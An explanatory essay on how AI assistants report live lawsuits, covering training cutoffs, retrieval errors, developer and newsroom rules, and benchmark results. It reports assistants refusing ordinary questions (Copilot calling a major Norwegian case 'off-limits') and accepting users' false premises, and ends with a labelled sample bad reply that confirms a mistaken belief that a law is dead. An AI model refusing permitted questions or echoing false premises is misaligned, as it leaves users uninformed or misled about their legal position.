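# How AI assistants should report on live litigation and fast-moving legal disputes

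## What a live legal dispute is and how an AI assistant learns about it

A live case is a legal dispute in which a court can still issue or change a ruling that affects the answer to someone's question. Suppose a state passes a law requiring food-delivery companies to publish what they pay their drivers, and a trade association sues to stop it. On Monday a federal judge orders the state not to enforce the law while the lawsuit continues. That evening the manager of a delivery company asks an AI assistant, a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whether the law applies. It replies, "The state cannot enforce the law," which is accurate at the time. On Thursday an appeals court grants a stay, an order that temporarily suspends a ruling or a proceeding. The stay suspends the judge's order, so the state can enforce the law again and the assistant's answer is no longer true.

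A better sentence would have been "On Monday a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the law," which is still true on Thursday and on any later day. But a manager who reads only that on Thursday will wrongly conclude that the company can ignore the law. The manager needs the latest ruling and an as-of date, which is the date up to which the assistant has checked its account of the case.

Whether a case counts as live depends on which question about it is being asked. Who sued whom is known on the day the lawsuit begins, but whether the delivery law is valid may stay undecided for years, and can still be undecided on appeal after the trial court has finished.

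### Who speaks in a dispute, and through which documents

In the invented case, the trade association is the plaintiff, the side that sues, and the state is the defendant. A civil case starts with a complaint, which the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines as a written statement of why the court has power over the dispute, what wrongs the defendant allegedly committed and what the plaintiff wants the court to do. The complaint's factual claims are allegations, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Legal Terms Glossary* describes as "the facts as one party claims they are". They remain allegations until a court finds them to be true.

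The defendant replies with an answer, and both sides then submit motions (requests that the judge decide something) and briefs (written arguments). All of these are filings, which are documents a party submits to a court to state its position. A filing carries a case number and a court's stamp, which makes it look more official than it is. When a news story attributes a fact to "court documents", the source may be only one side's lawyers.

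In a criminal case, a prosecutor brings the case instead of a plaintiff. Charges for serious crimes usually come in an indictment. A grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens hears the prosecutors' evidence and issues the indictment if it finds probable cause. The grand jury does not decide guilt, so U.S. Courts defines each count in an indictment as an allegation.

Judges issue orders and opinions. An order is a judge's decision or command in the case, such as setting a new deadline or blocking a state law. An opinion explains the reasons. Federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three, and a judge who disagrees with the result may publish a dissent. Only the majority opinion can bind courts in later cases, and a quote from a dissent does not show what the court ordered.

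The docket is the court's dated list of everything filed and ordered in a case. It is the closest thing to a complete history, but it lists the parties' requests alongside the judge's decisions, and a careless reader can mistake one for the other. A party that loses on an issue may appeal, which means asking a higher court to review the decision. If the higher court reverses, the case often continues because the court also remands it, sending it back to the lower court for more work.

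A case's procedural stage is the point it has reached, such as complaint, trial or appeal. A preliminary ruling governs the situation while the case continues. It does not finally decide the merits, meaning the legal question the plaintiff brought the case to settle. A final judgment ends the case in one court, though the losing side may still be able to appeal.

Officials, reporters and commentators also discuss the case outside the courtroom. On Thursday afternoon, the state's attorney general announces that the appeals court has "upheld" the delivery law. The association's lawyer calls the stay a brief pause. A reporter writes that the law is back in force, and a law professor predicts on a podcast that the Supreme Court will take the case. All four are talking about the same two-page order. The attorney general is a public official who also speaks for the defendant, which a reader of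 the announcement could easily forget. An assistant that searches the web that evening may well find all four statements before the order.

### Three questions that users run together

Suppose the manager now asks, "Did the court throw out the delivery law?" This single question mixes up what has happened, what that means in law and what will happen next, and the evidence for each is different.

The court record documents what has happened in a dispute so far. For example, if a judge barred enforcement on Monday and an appeals court stayed that order on Thursday, anyone with access to the docket can check both rulings.

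Working out the legal effect of these events takes interpretation. Here it is easy to see that the state is allowed to enforce the law for now and that no court has finally decided whether the law is valid, but interpretation can be harder. If Monday's order had protected only the association's members, a company outside the association would have needed to know who the order covered, and a headline saying that a judge had "blocked the law" would have misled it. Lawyers sometimes disagree about such points in good faith. Each new order can also change the legal position, but not the record of earlier events.

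An assistant can only forecast what will happen next in a dispute, because no document contains the answer. It can report a judge's remarks at a hearing or the outcomes of similar cases as evidence for a prediction, since these may suggest that one result is more likely.

Keeping the questions apart makes it easier to see what went wrong in a bad answer. An assistant that missed the stay needs a better search. One that found the stay but writes that the court "upheld" the law has misunderstood the stay's legal meaning, and more searching may not help, because the attorney general used the same word. If it adds that the state will therefore win, it is treating a temporary order as a prediction about the merits. Users make mistakes too. "Now that the law is dead, can we delete our pay records?" rests on the false premise that the law is dead, and the assistant has to correct that before it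 can give sensible advice about the records.

### What an assistant knows from training

An assistant has two sources of information about a case. One is the huge body of text that its developer gathers to train the assistant's language model. That text contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff.

A model's training cutoff is always in the past, even on the day the model is released. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, including the newer Fable 5.2, so by early December their training was at least five months behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. These gaps are much longer than the three days it took for an answer to become wrong in the invented case.

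A single date also describes the cutoff only roughly. Anthropic separates the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For one of its older models, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that the training data ran to July of that year. The model may therefore know little about what happened in a case during those five months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

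Some of the reasons lie in how developers assemble training data. *Dated Data* (2024) studied an earlier generation of models and estimated their effective cutoffs, the dates to which their knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia, corresponds. For many models, this date differed drastically from the reported cutoff. The paper found that large web archives contain material that does not match the archive's date. It also found that removing duplicate documents, a standard step in preparing the data, works imperfectly, so old versions of a page can remain alongside the current one.

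News coverage of a lawsuit probably causes a similar problem, even when every article carries the right date. The filing of a prominent case and the first order against the government can produce hundreds of stories, and unrelated articles mention the order as background for months afterwards. A later reversal may get only a day of coverage, and if it came shortly before the training cutoff, other articles had no time to repeat it. The model's training text will therefore contain "a judge blocked the law" far more often than "an appeals court let the law take effect", although the second statement is the current one.

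An assistant is therefore most likely to misreport lawsuits that began before its model's training cutoff. The model can describe the parties, the judge and the arguments in fluent detail, with no sign that its account stops partway through the case. If a lawsuit began after the cutoff, the model has no information about it, and a well-behaved assistant can say so.

### What retrieval adds, and where it fails

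The other source is retrieval, in which the assistant searches for documents while answering. It turns the user's question into one or more search queries, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the model reads some of them and bases its answer on them. The answer can then include events from after the training cutoff, even from the same day, but only if the search finds the right page.

Whether a chatbot answers questions about recent news correctly depends heavily on whether it finds the right source. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou report testing six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC News stories, put them to the chatbots on the day the stories appeared, and had the 1,497 wrong answers sorted by cause. In 38.8% of these, the chatbot had failed to find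 relevant content. In another 32.7%, it had relied on a source that covered the same theme but gave different facts. One question was about the share of the world's merchant mariners who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry website that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. When a chatbot did retrieve a correct source, it almost always answered correctly.

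The test covered general news, and developers have since replaced most of the models in it. Still, substitute sources are a particular danger in a live case, because one is nearly always available. Monday's article about the delivery law names the same parties, court and statute as Thursday's. It may even match the query better, if the user asks whether a judge "blocked" the law and Thursday's reporters wrote "stayed". Older articles also outnumber newer ones in search results, for the same reasons as in training data. A careful assistant can notice that its newest source is several days old and search again, but this won't help if no search returns the latest order.

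AI assistants can't open some pages. Three of the six chatbots in the Stanford test virtually never cited the BBC, although every question came from BBC reporting. Suzgun and Zou attribute this at least partly to the BBC's restrictions on AI companies that copy its pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that many publishers have tried to block such copying, and that readers may not realise their answers are incomplete as a result. A news site that the assistant isn't permitted to open might have a good account of Thursday's stay.

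An assistant that finds the right pages still has to distinguish between them. In the same article, Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, says that an AI model "flattens everything into just one equal plane of source material". For a lawsuit, that would mean giving equal weight to the appeals court's order, the attorney general's announcement and the professor's podcast. Hagar was describing past research on news, and newer models may do better. But the announcement is written to be quoted, and the order is usually the shortest and hardest to read of the three.

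### How many people get news this way, and how far they trust it

A minority of people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% do so rarely and 65% never. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use across the many countries in its annual survey had risen from 7% to 10%, with 1% naming AI as their main source. Press Gazette, writing about that survey, noted that use was not rising in the US or the UK. This fits poorly with Pew's result, but Pew asked a different question later in the year.

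Many more people see AI accounts of the news without using a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns its summaries off for some searches about breaking news but shows them for searches about the background to a story. A question about a year-old lawsuit could easily be treated as a background search, even on the day an appeals court rules.

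In the Reuters Institute survey, only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, but the figure is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports a much higher figure from a separate nine-country survey, where 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted the answers. The gap probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them, since people who have chosen a tool tend to think well of what it gave them. In Simon's survey, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, while only 21% said they get more reliable information from it than elsewhere. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across news there that they think is inaccurate.

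An out-of-date ruling is harder to notice than an absurd claim, and readers usually have to open the source to catch it. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through to the original story, so at most about half of users do so regularly. Some treat the citation itself as the check. In a study of only twenty people by Hagar's team, participants said they scan the list of sources for names such as CNN or the *New York Times* and trust the answer accordingly, often without clicking, Columbia Journalism Review reports. A manager who reads that the state cannot enforce the delivery law, and sees a trusted newspaper's name beside the claim, has to click to learn that the newspaper published its story on Monday.

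## The rules AI developers and newsrooms set for such answers

An editor who ran Monday's story about the delivery law has newsroom rules to follow after Thursday's stay, covering whom to call, how to attribute a claim and when to correct a story. AI developers also publish rules for their assistants, some of them very long, but little in them concerns courts. An assistant mostly has to work out how to describe a live case from general instructions about honesty, politics and recent events.

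### What the developers publish

OpenAI sets out rules for its models in the Model Spec, which it revises several times a year. It presents the rules as a target and does not claim that its models already meet them. The 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists ways to limit the damage from an assistant's mistakes, including "expressing uncertainty" and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), made objectivity the default.

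The revision of 18 August 2026 is more relevant to live cases. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarifies how an assistant should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change would apply to the manager who assumes that the delivery law is dead, and the second to an assistant that can't search. But OpenAI mentions no rule about lawsuits, allegations or people accused of crimes in its notes on the four revisions from September 2025 to August 2026.

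Anthropic's main document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026). It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. However, it calls giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of its honesty norms. It also asks Claude to be careful with its opinions, because Claude talks to a great many people at once and could shift public opinion in a way that no single person could.

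The constitution also limits what operators, the companies that build products on Claude, can make it do. If the trade association put a Claude chatbot on its website, it could tell the chatbot not to discuss the lawsuit, but it could not have the chatbot tell visitors that the stay never happened, because operators may not instruct Claude to give false information that could deceive users.

More detailed instructions come in the system prompt, a text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the prompt for that model, dated 1 September 2026. It contains nothing on how to report a court case. A question about the delivery law would instead fall under several general instructions:

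- On contested political topics, Claude may keep its opinion to itself and give "a fair, accurate overview of existing positions". It can decline to give a one-word answer if the issue is complex or contested.
- On legal questions, Claude supplies the facts a person needs to make a decision, avoids confident recommendations and notes that it isn't a lawyer.
- On recent events, Claude gives its latest information, warns that it may be outdated and suggests a web search. Without search, it "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after its training cutoff.

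The published prompt is only part of what Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these texts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps, and that updates to them do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies use the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes asking Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentions. The model replied that it also receives unpublished instructions, including guidelines on web search and citation. Any rule Anthropic has on citing court documents is probably among these, so the lack of one in the published prompt is weak evidence that none exists.

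Anthropic has written instructions for at least one specific dispute. Willison quotes a notice in the prompt for another model, Claude Opus 5, about the US export controls of June 2026, which had led to a suspension of access to some of Anthropic's models. In the notice, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm what happened, give a fair account without opinions and look for newer information, since "things may have developed". These would be good instructions for any live case. But a developer can't write a notice for every lawsuit, and Anthropic knew about this dispute because it was involved.

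xAI, the maker of Grok, took a different approach to the press. The prompt it published in July 2025 told Grok to find sources representing all parties when a question concerned current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The first half would send Grok to both sides' filings, which is sensible. The second half could lead it to discount an experienced court reporter, although the parties have far more reason to slant their accounts. Google's overview of its Gemini app describes an assistant that offers several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. Whether the appeals court stayed Monday's order is not a subjective topic, so this doesn't help with the manager's question.

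### What newsrooms and Wikipedia require

Court reporters follow a much more specific routine of attributing each untested claim to the person or document that makes it and asking the other side for its account. The Associated Press, a news agency, requires its journalists to make a serious effort to reach anyone a story may show in a bad light and allow a reasonable time for a reply. The BBC's editorial guidelines give people accused of wrongdoing a right of reply. Reuters, another agency, tells its staff to correct errors openly, so that readers can see what changed.

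These rules don't require equal space for both sides. The BBC requires "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality suited to the subject and the evidence. A reporter covering a verdict can lead with the verdict and give the losing side a paragraph further down.

Newsrooms have found it hard to follow cases to their outcome. Reporters can write up an arrest quickly, but the prosecutor may drop the charges months later, when no reporter is following the case. The arrest story stays online and comes up in searches for the suspect's name. In 2021 AP stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes because it was unlikely to cover those cases after the arrest.

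Wikipedia's volunteers write about the same events without reporters of their own, so their position is closer to an assistant's. Their guidance on breaking news warns that early reports often contain serious errors and advises waiting a day or two rather than helping to spread a false rumour. Editors must seriously consider leaving out an accusation of crime against someone who is not a public figure unless a court has convicted that person. The style manual also discourages words such as "currently", which go out of date unnoticed, and recommends giving a date instead.

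### The EBU and BBC checklist

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to turn newsroom values into a standard for assistants. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) draws on a study in which journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from mid-2025 and found a significant problem in almost half. According to the toolkit, a good answer has four parts:

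- It is accurate, including its names, dates and direct quotes.
- It provides context, which covers the facts and viewpoints a user needs and the level of certainty each claim deserves.
- It separates opinion from fact and attributes the opinions.
- It gives sources for its key claims, so that the user can check them.

According to the paper, the last of these is needed because no human editor reviews an assistant's answer before the user reads it, so the user needs a way to check it.

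The toolkit then lists failures, most with an example or two. The sourcing list is the longest, with fourteen kinds of error in five groups. The table applies each group to the delivery law.

| Group | Errors that EBU lists | How it could happen with the delivery law |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | No sources at all; no source for a key claim | The answer states that the law is in force and cites nothing |
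| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant; too many or too few; out of date; wrong type, such as satire; poor editorial control; partisan without disclosure | The answer relies on Monday's article, or on the attorney general's announcement without mentioning that the attorney general represents the state |
| Unsupported claims | The cited source does not contain or support the claim | The answer cites the stay as proof that the law is valid |
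| Sources that are hard to check | Paywalled, in another language or only a home page; an invented link | The answer links to the court's home page instead of the order |
| Misleading attribution | Wrongly saying that an outlet has no coverage; naming an outlet without linking to it; crediting an outlet with a news agency's work | The answer cites three newspapers that all printed the same agency report, so one account looks like three |

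Assistants can also easily make several errors about a lawsuit that are not on the sourcing list. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, repeated the White House's explanation of its tariff calculations as fact, although several economists had disputed it. An assistant makes the same mistake if it repeats the attorney general's word "upheld" as fact. When asked whether surrogacy is legal in the Czech Republic, the AI search engine Perplexity said it was completely banned, but Czech law neither permits nor prohibits it. Users often want to know whether something is legal, and assistants need to be able to say that no rule settles the question yet.

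The toolkit treats over-confident tone, where an answer sounds more certain than the facts available to the assistant justify, as a failure in its own right. ChatGPT, for example, said in its own voice that the French politician Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". The sentence contains no checkable error, so a fact-checker could pass it, but a reader would mistake a guess about history for an established judgement.

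The checklist has no category for mistaking one kind of court ruling for another, such as a stay for a decision on the merits. An evaluator could file that error under missing context or lack of fidelity to the source, but might not notice it without some legal knowledge. The authors say the list isn't exhaustive.

### Do newsroom rules suit an assistant?

There are good reasons to doubt it. A newspaper publishes one story for everyone, but an assistant writes a new answer for each person, who may have a narrow practical question. The manager wants to know whether to publish the drivers' pay, and a balanced account of the lawsuit, with a quote from each side, could make the answer hard to find.

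An assistant also can't do some of the things the rules require, such as calling the association's lawyer for comment. It can look for the association's filings and public statements, but it can't write "the association did not respond", because it never asked. If a newspaper reported on Monday that the association had declined to comment, the assistant should attribute that to the newspaper and give the date.

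Corrections are harder for an assistant than for a newspaper, which can attach one to the article for later readers to see. An assistant's answer stays in one person's chat history, or in an email the person has already forwarded, and the assistant doesn't normally go back to it when the case changes. The assistant therefore has to help readers tell later whether the answer is out of date, by giving the date of the ruling, the date the answer was current and the event that could change it. "As of Thursday evening the state can enforce the law, but the appeals court has not yet ruled on the appeal itself" will still make sense to someone who opens the chat a month later.

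Newsroom rules are also written for reporters who keep their opinions out of a story, but users regularly ask an assistant for its opinion and may ask again if it declines. Anthropic's prompt lets Claude withhold its opinion on contested political topics. This seems right for "Is the delivery law a good idea?", but "Did the appeals court say the law is constitutional?" is a factual question, and the answer is no. An assistant misapplies the rule if it declines to answer the second question because the subject is political.

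The best argument for keeping newsroom standards is scale. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, because its way of responding works more like a policy than an individual choice. They apply this mainly to potentially dangerous requests, but it also fits questions about lawsuits well. If a thousand people ask about the delivery law on Thursday night and the assistant wrongly tells most of them that a judge has blocked it, the effect is similar to a newspaper printing the mistake, except that no editor sees all the answers and no rival outlet points out the error.

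Finding out how a case ended may even be easier for an assistant than for a newsroom. AP stopped naming some suspects because it could not follow every minor case, but an assistant with search only has to look for the outcome each time someone asks. If it finds an arrest report and nothing later, AP's reasoning applies in full, because the assistant would be spreading an accusation without knowing how the case ended.

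### Where the rules pull apart

Suppose the delivery case goes to trial. The association argues that the pay figures are trade secrets, and the state replies that the companies have already published them. After hearing the evidence, the judge finds that the state is right. A user then asks, "Were the figures secret?"

An answer that only gives each side a paragraph would look fair but leave out the most important fact. Claude could produce one by treating the lawsuit as a political topic and summarising the positions. Anthropic's 2026 post on election safeguards describes training Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, but equal rigour will often show that one of two factual claims is wrong. The ban on evasive answers in Claude's constitution, OpenAI's default of objectivity and the BBC's "due" impartiality all point towards reporting that finding.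 The EBU toolkit lists false balance as an error. Because a court isn't a party to the dispute, xAI's 2025 instruction to represent all parties doesn't settle how to report what the court finds.

A good answer would be "The judge found after a trial that the companies had already published the figures. The association disagrees and has appealed." It attributes the finding to the court, so it stays true if a higher court reverses the decision. Before the trial, the answer needs to be different because the assistant has only two competing allegations and no finding to report.

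Brevity can conflict with context. In its prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude to keep caveats brief, while the EBU toolkit requires enough detail to avoid misleading the user. In a live case, the date and the type of ruling are part of the answer, so an assistant should not cut them as caveats. Both can fit in one line, as in "Yes, for now. An appeals court put the judge's order on hold on Thursday."

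The rules also differ on very recent news. The manager has to decide tonight and can't wait two days, as a Wikipedia editor can. Suppose the manager writes, "The appeals court stayed the order this afternoon, so what do we do?" and the assistant has no search tool. Under Anthropic's prompt, Claude should neither confirm nor deny the stay, but it could still explain what would follow if the manager is right, and how to check. Under OpenAI's August revision, the stay might count as an unsupported premise, which a model could mistakenly treat as false. In an example from the EBU toolkit, Google's Gemini was asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It called the idea a misconception and listed possible reasons for the user's confusion, although two astronauts had spent over nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

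Rules that protect people can conflict with the duty to inform, and the toolkit counts two assistants' answers about Norwegian cases as failures, one for saying too little and the other for saying too much. Copilot refused to discuss a doctor accused of abusing patients, calling the topic "off-limits", although it was one of the country's biggest news stories. In the other case, ChatGPT named a young victim whom Norwegian outlets had generally chosen not to identify. Norway's press code advises against identifying children in such court cases, and Wikipedia's rule on accused people also tends to favour leaving information out. Askell and colleagues, however, warn that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. An assistant could have satisfied all of these rules by describing the charges and the stage each case had reached, without naming the child.

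## Finding out where the case stands today

Before an assistant can describe the stage a case has reached, it has to find out what that stage is. This takes six steps, in this order:

1. Recognise that the case may be live.
2. Search, even if the model already seems to know the answer.
3. Find the latest event on the docket or, failing that, the latest dated report.
4. Check for a later stay, appeal or settlement.
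5. Compare the user's question with the evidence and correct any false premise.
6. Answer with an as-of date.

A careful paralegal would do all this out of habit, but in tests assistants have gone wrong at several of these steps.

### Searching when the model already knows the case

Some questions mention a lawsuit, a criminal charge or an appeal, which makes it obvious that a case may be live. But the manager of the delivery company might ask only "Do we have to publish what we pay our drivers?" without knowing that anyone has sued. An assistant should therefore assume that any question about a new or disputed law may involve a live case. It should also check a case that it remembers as finished, because the losing side may have appealed after the training cutoff. An unnecessary search wastes a few seconds, which is far less harmful than telling a company to ignore a law that is back in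 force.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Stanford test described earlier, in which six chatbots answered multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC news. To measure how much searching helps, the researchers also ran chatbots with web search switched off on the questions about the US and Canada. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%; random guessing would score 20%. Grok 4's errors rose from less than one a day to about twelve, out of 25 questions.

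Models often don't indicate that their knowledge is out of date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested two models on German statutes that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a notice ending the lease. The landlord replies that the objection needed a handwritten signature, which was true until the law changed on 1 January 2025. Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of 115 such questions right and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 24%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing might have scored higher. Both models had instructions to indicate when they lacked information, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did so and Claude did so only 22 times. Both models are now old, but any model that answers without searching can make the same mistake about a law that changed after its cutoff.

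### Finding the latest event

The docket is the best place to look for the latest event in a case, but US federal courts generally charge for docket access, so an assistant will often have to work from news reports and public statements. It needs the date of each event as well as the date of each article, because an article published on Friday may describe only Monday's order.

With search switched on, the best chatbots were good at finding the day's news. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of all the questions correctly, and three others scored above 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. But these scores overstate how well the chatbots do without answer options, because each question came with five possible answers, one of them correct. On a later day, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy across the six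 chatbots fell from 87% to about 71% without them. The lower figure is a better guide for lawsuits, since users asking about a lawsuit don't supply a list of possible answers.

The largest cause of wrong answers was searches that found nothing relevant, and these tended to concern very local details and little-known people. Users who ask about a county court dispute, which perhaps one newspaper has covered, may therefore be more likely to get a wrong answer.

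The rarer errors also matter for lawsuits. In 8.2% of the wrong answers, the chatbot found the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. An assistant could likewise read about Thursday's stay and still answer from its memory of Monday's order. In another 1.5%, the chatbot lost or misapplied a qualifier, such as whether a measure was proposed or enacted. Confusion about dates accounted for only 1.8%, but Suzgun and colleagues think the true share is higher because many such mistakes were counted in other categories.

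A story that changes from day to day is harder still. The evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU's October 2025 study with the BBC, which led to the EBU toolkit. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions, all asked by real audiences, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added. Of the 2,709 core answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had a significant issue with accuracy and 14% with context.

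The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises for days, and articles with earlier figures stay online. The Finnish public broadcaster Yle noted that assistants "often combine information from articles published at different times". In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

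One of the study's examples concerns Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the police had begun the new investigation while the appeal was still under way. Both events were real, but the wrong order made the police look as if they had waited for the court. The BBC journalist who assessed the answer called it "materially unfair" to the police.

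Developers have since replaced the models in this study; ChatGPT, for example, was running GPT-4o. Among the answers that the BBC assessed, the share with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do. Readers can therefore infer little from the 45% figure about how often a current assistant fails, but the study is still useful for the kinds of mistake it documents.

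An assistant can avoid merging dates by listing the events in order before it writes. For the delivery law, the list would be "Monday: judge bars enforcement. Thursday: appeals court stays the judge's order." It should then search for later events, using the case name with words such as "stay", "appeal", "reversed", "dismissed" and "settlement". The appeals court keeps its own docket under a different case number, so an assistant that checks only the trial court's docket could miss the stay. A settlement is even easier to miss, because it can end a lawsuit without any ruling for reporters to cover.

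### When the newest law is the wrong one

An assistant that always looks for the latest development can mistakenly apply a new law to earlier events. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened. If the state amends the delivery law in spring and halves the fines, a company that failed to publish its pay figures in winter may still face the old fine.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* with TALD-Bench, a collection of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but those statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from a sample of the cases, and scored how well each model identified the provisions the court had applied. Every model scored above 70% when the court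 had applied the new Code and below 25% when it had applied the older law. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from citing the Code where an older statute governed.

Lack of legal knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. The models were right at least 88% of the time when shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from. They also correctly answered over 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law. They did worse when they had to supply the version themselves. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another test on Chinese law, the best model named the version of a statute in force on a given date only 61% of the time.

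Most of the models did better on the older-law cases when Huang and colleagues reminded them to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applied retroactively. GPT-5.4's score rose from 24% to 42% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from under 15% to 47%, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 10%.

The German study supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Some of its questions depend on law that has since changed. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, five months before a new rule allowed this. The table shows how often the models reached the right result on these questions and on the others. The last column shows the results when the system retrieved statutes from a database of dated versions and discarded every version that was not in force on the date of the events.

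| Question type | Model | No search | Web search | Dated statute database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Law changed after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| An older version governs | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| An older version governs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| An older version governs | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

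Web search helped both Claude models a great deal and the other models little or not at all. It also worked better for questions set after October 2014 than for earlier ones, which Prior and colleagues attribute to search tools that favour current text. They call their evidence for a general bias towards newer law mixed, because they found no significant difference between the two periods without web search.

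In the German test of recent changes, models applied law that was too old, and in the Chinese test they applied law that was too new. Both errors may happen because a model falls back on the version most familiar from its training. The remedy for both is to establish the date of the events before choosing the law.

That applies to court orders as well. Suppose the manager asks in December, "Could the state have enforced the law against us on Tuesday of that week?" The answer is no. The stay is the newer ruling, but it came on Thursday, and on Tuesday the judge's order still barred enforcement. Whether the state could later fine a company for what it did that day is a separate legal question, and the assistant should not guess.

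### Correcting the user's premise

Users often get some detail of a case wrong, and an assistant that accepts the mistake will build its answer on it. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one fact in each of a set of questions about US and Canadian news. One question asked for the make-up of the group of six people who survived an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The options included "Insufficient information to answer" and a description that the BBC's article had given of the nine people who died. The researchers counted a chatbot as correct if it declined to choose a false answer, and they also recorded whether it pointed out the mistake.

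| Chatbot | Correct on all same-day questions | Noticed the false premise | Correct on false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

Detecting a mistake in a question did not always lead to a correct answer. A chatbot can detect the mistake by comparing the question with what it has read, but it still has to find the right facts and act on them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet often identified the false detail, then failed to find the true one or chose a wrong option anyway. Grok 4 detected fewer mistakes, but its searches often turned up the correct facts, which steered it away from the false answers. In a real conversation, if a chatbot doesn't mention a user's mistake, the user might keep believing it.

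The test asked each chatbot only 100 questions, and its multiple-choice format may exaggerate the failures. A chatbot might explain that the description fits the victims and then select it as the closest match, which the researchers would mark wrong even though a user would have learned the truth. GPT-5's result is harder to excuse because it accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

Suzgun and colleagues also describe how searching can make the problem worse, because the chatbots tended to take the user's version of events as true and then look for information that fitted it. When asked about a lawsuit, an assistant can reduce this risk by leaving the user's conclusion out of the search query. For example, "delivery pay law court ruling" is better than "delivery pay law struck down", which will favour articles that seem to confirm the mistake.

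Suppose the manager writes on Friday morning, "Now that the law is dead, can we delete our pay records?" A bad reply would be:

> Yes. Since the court struck down the law, you no longer need to keep pay records to comply with it. You may still want to keep them for tax purposes.

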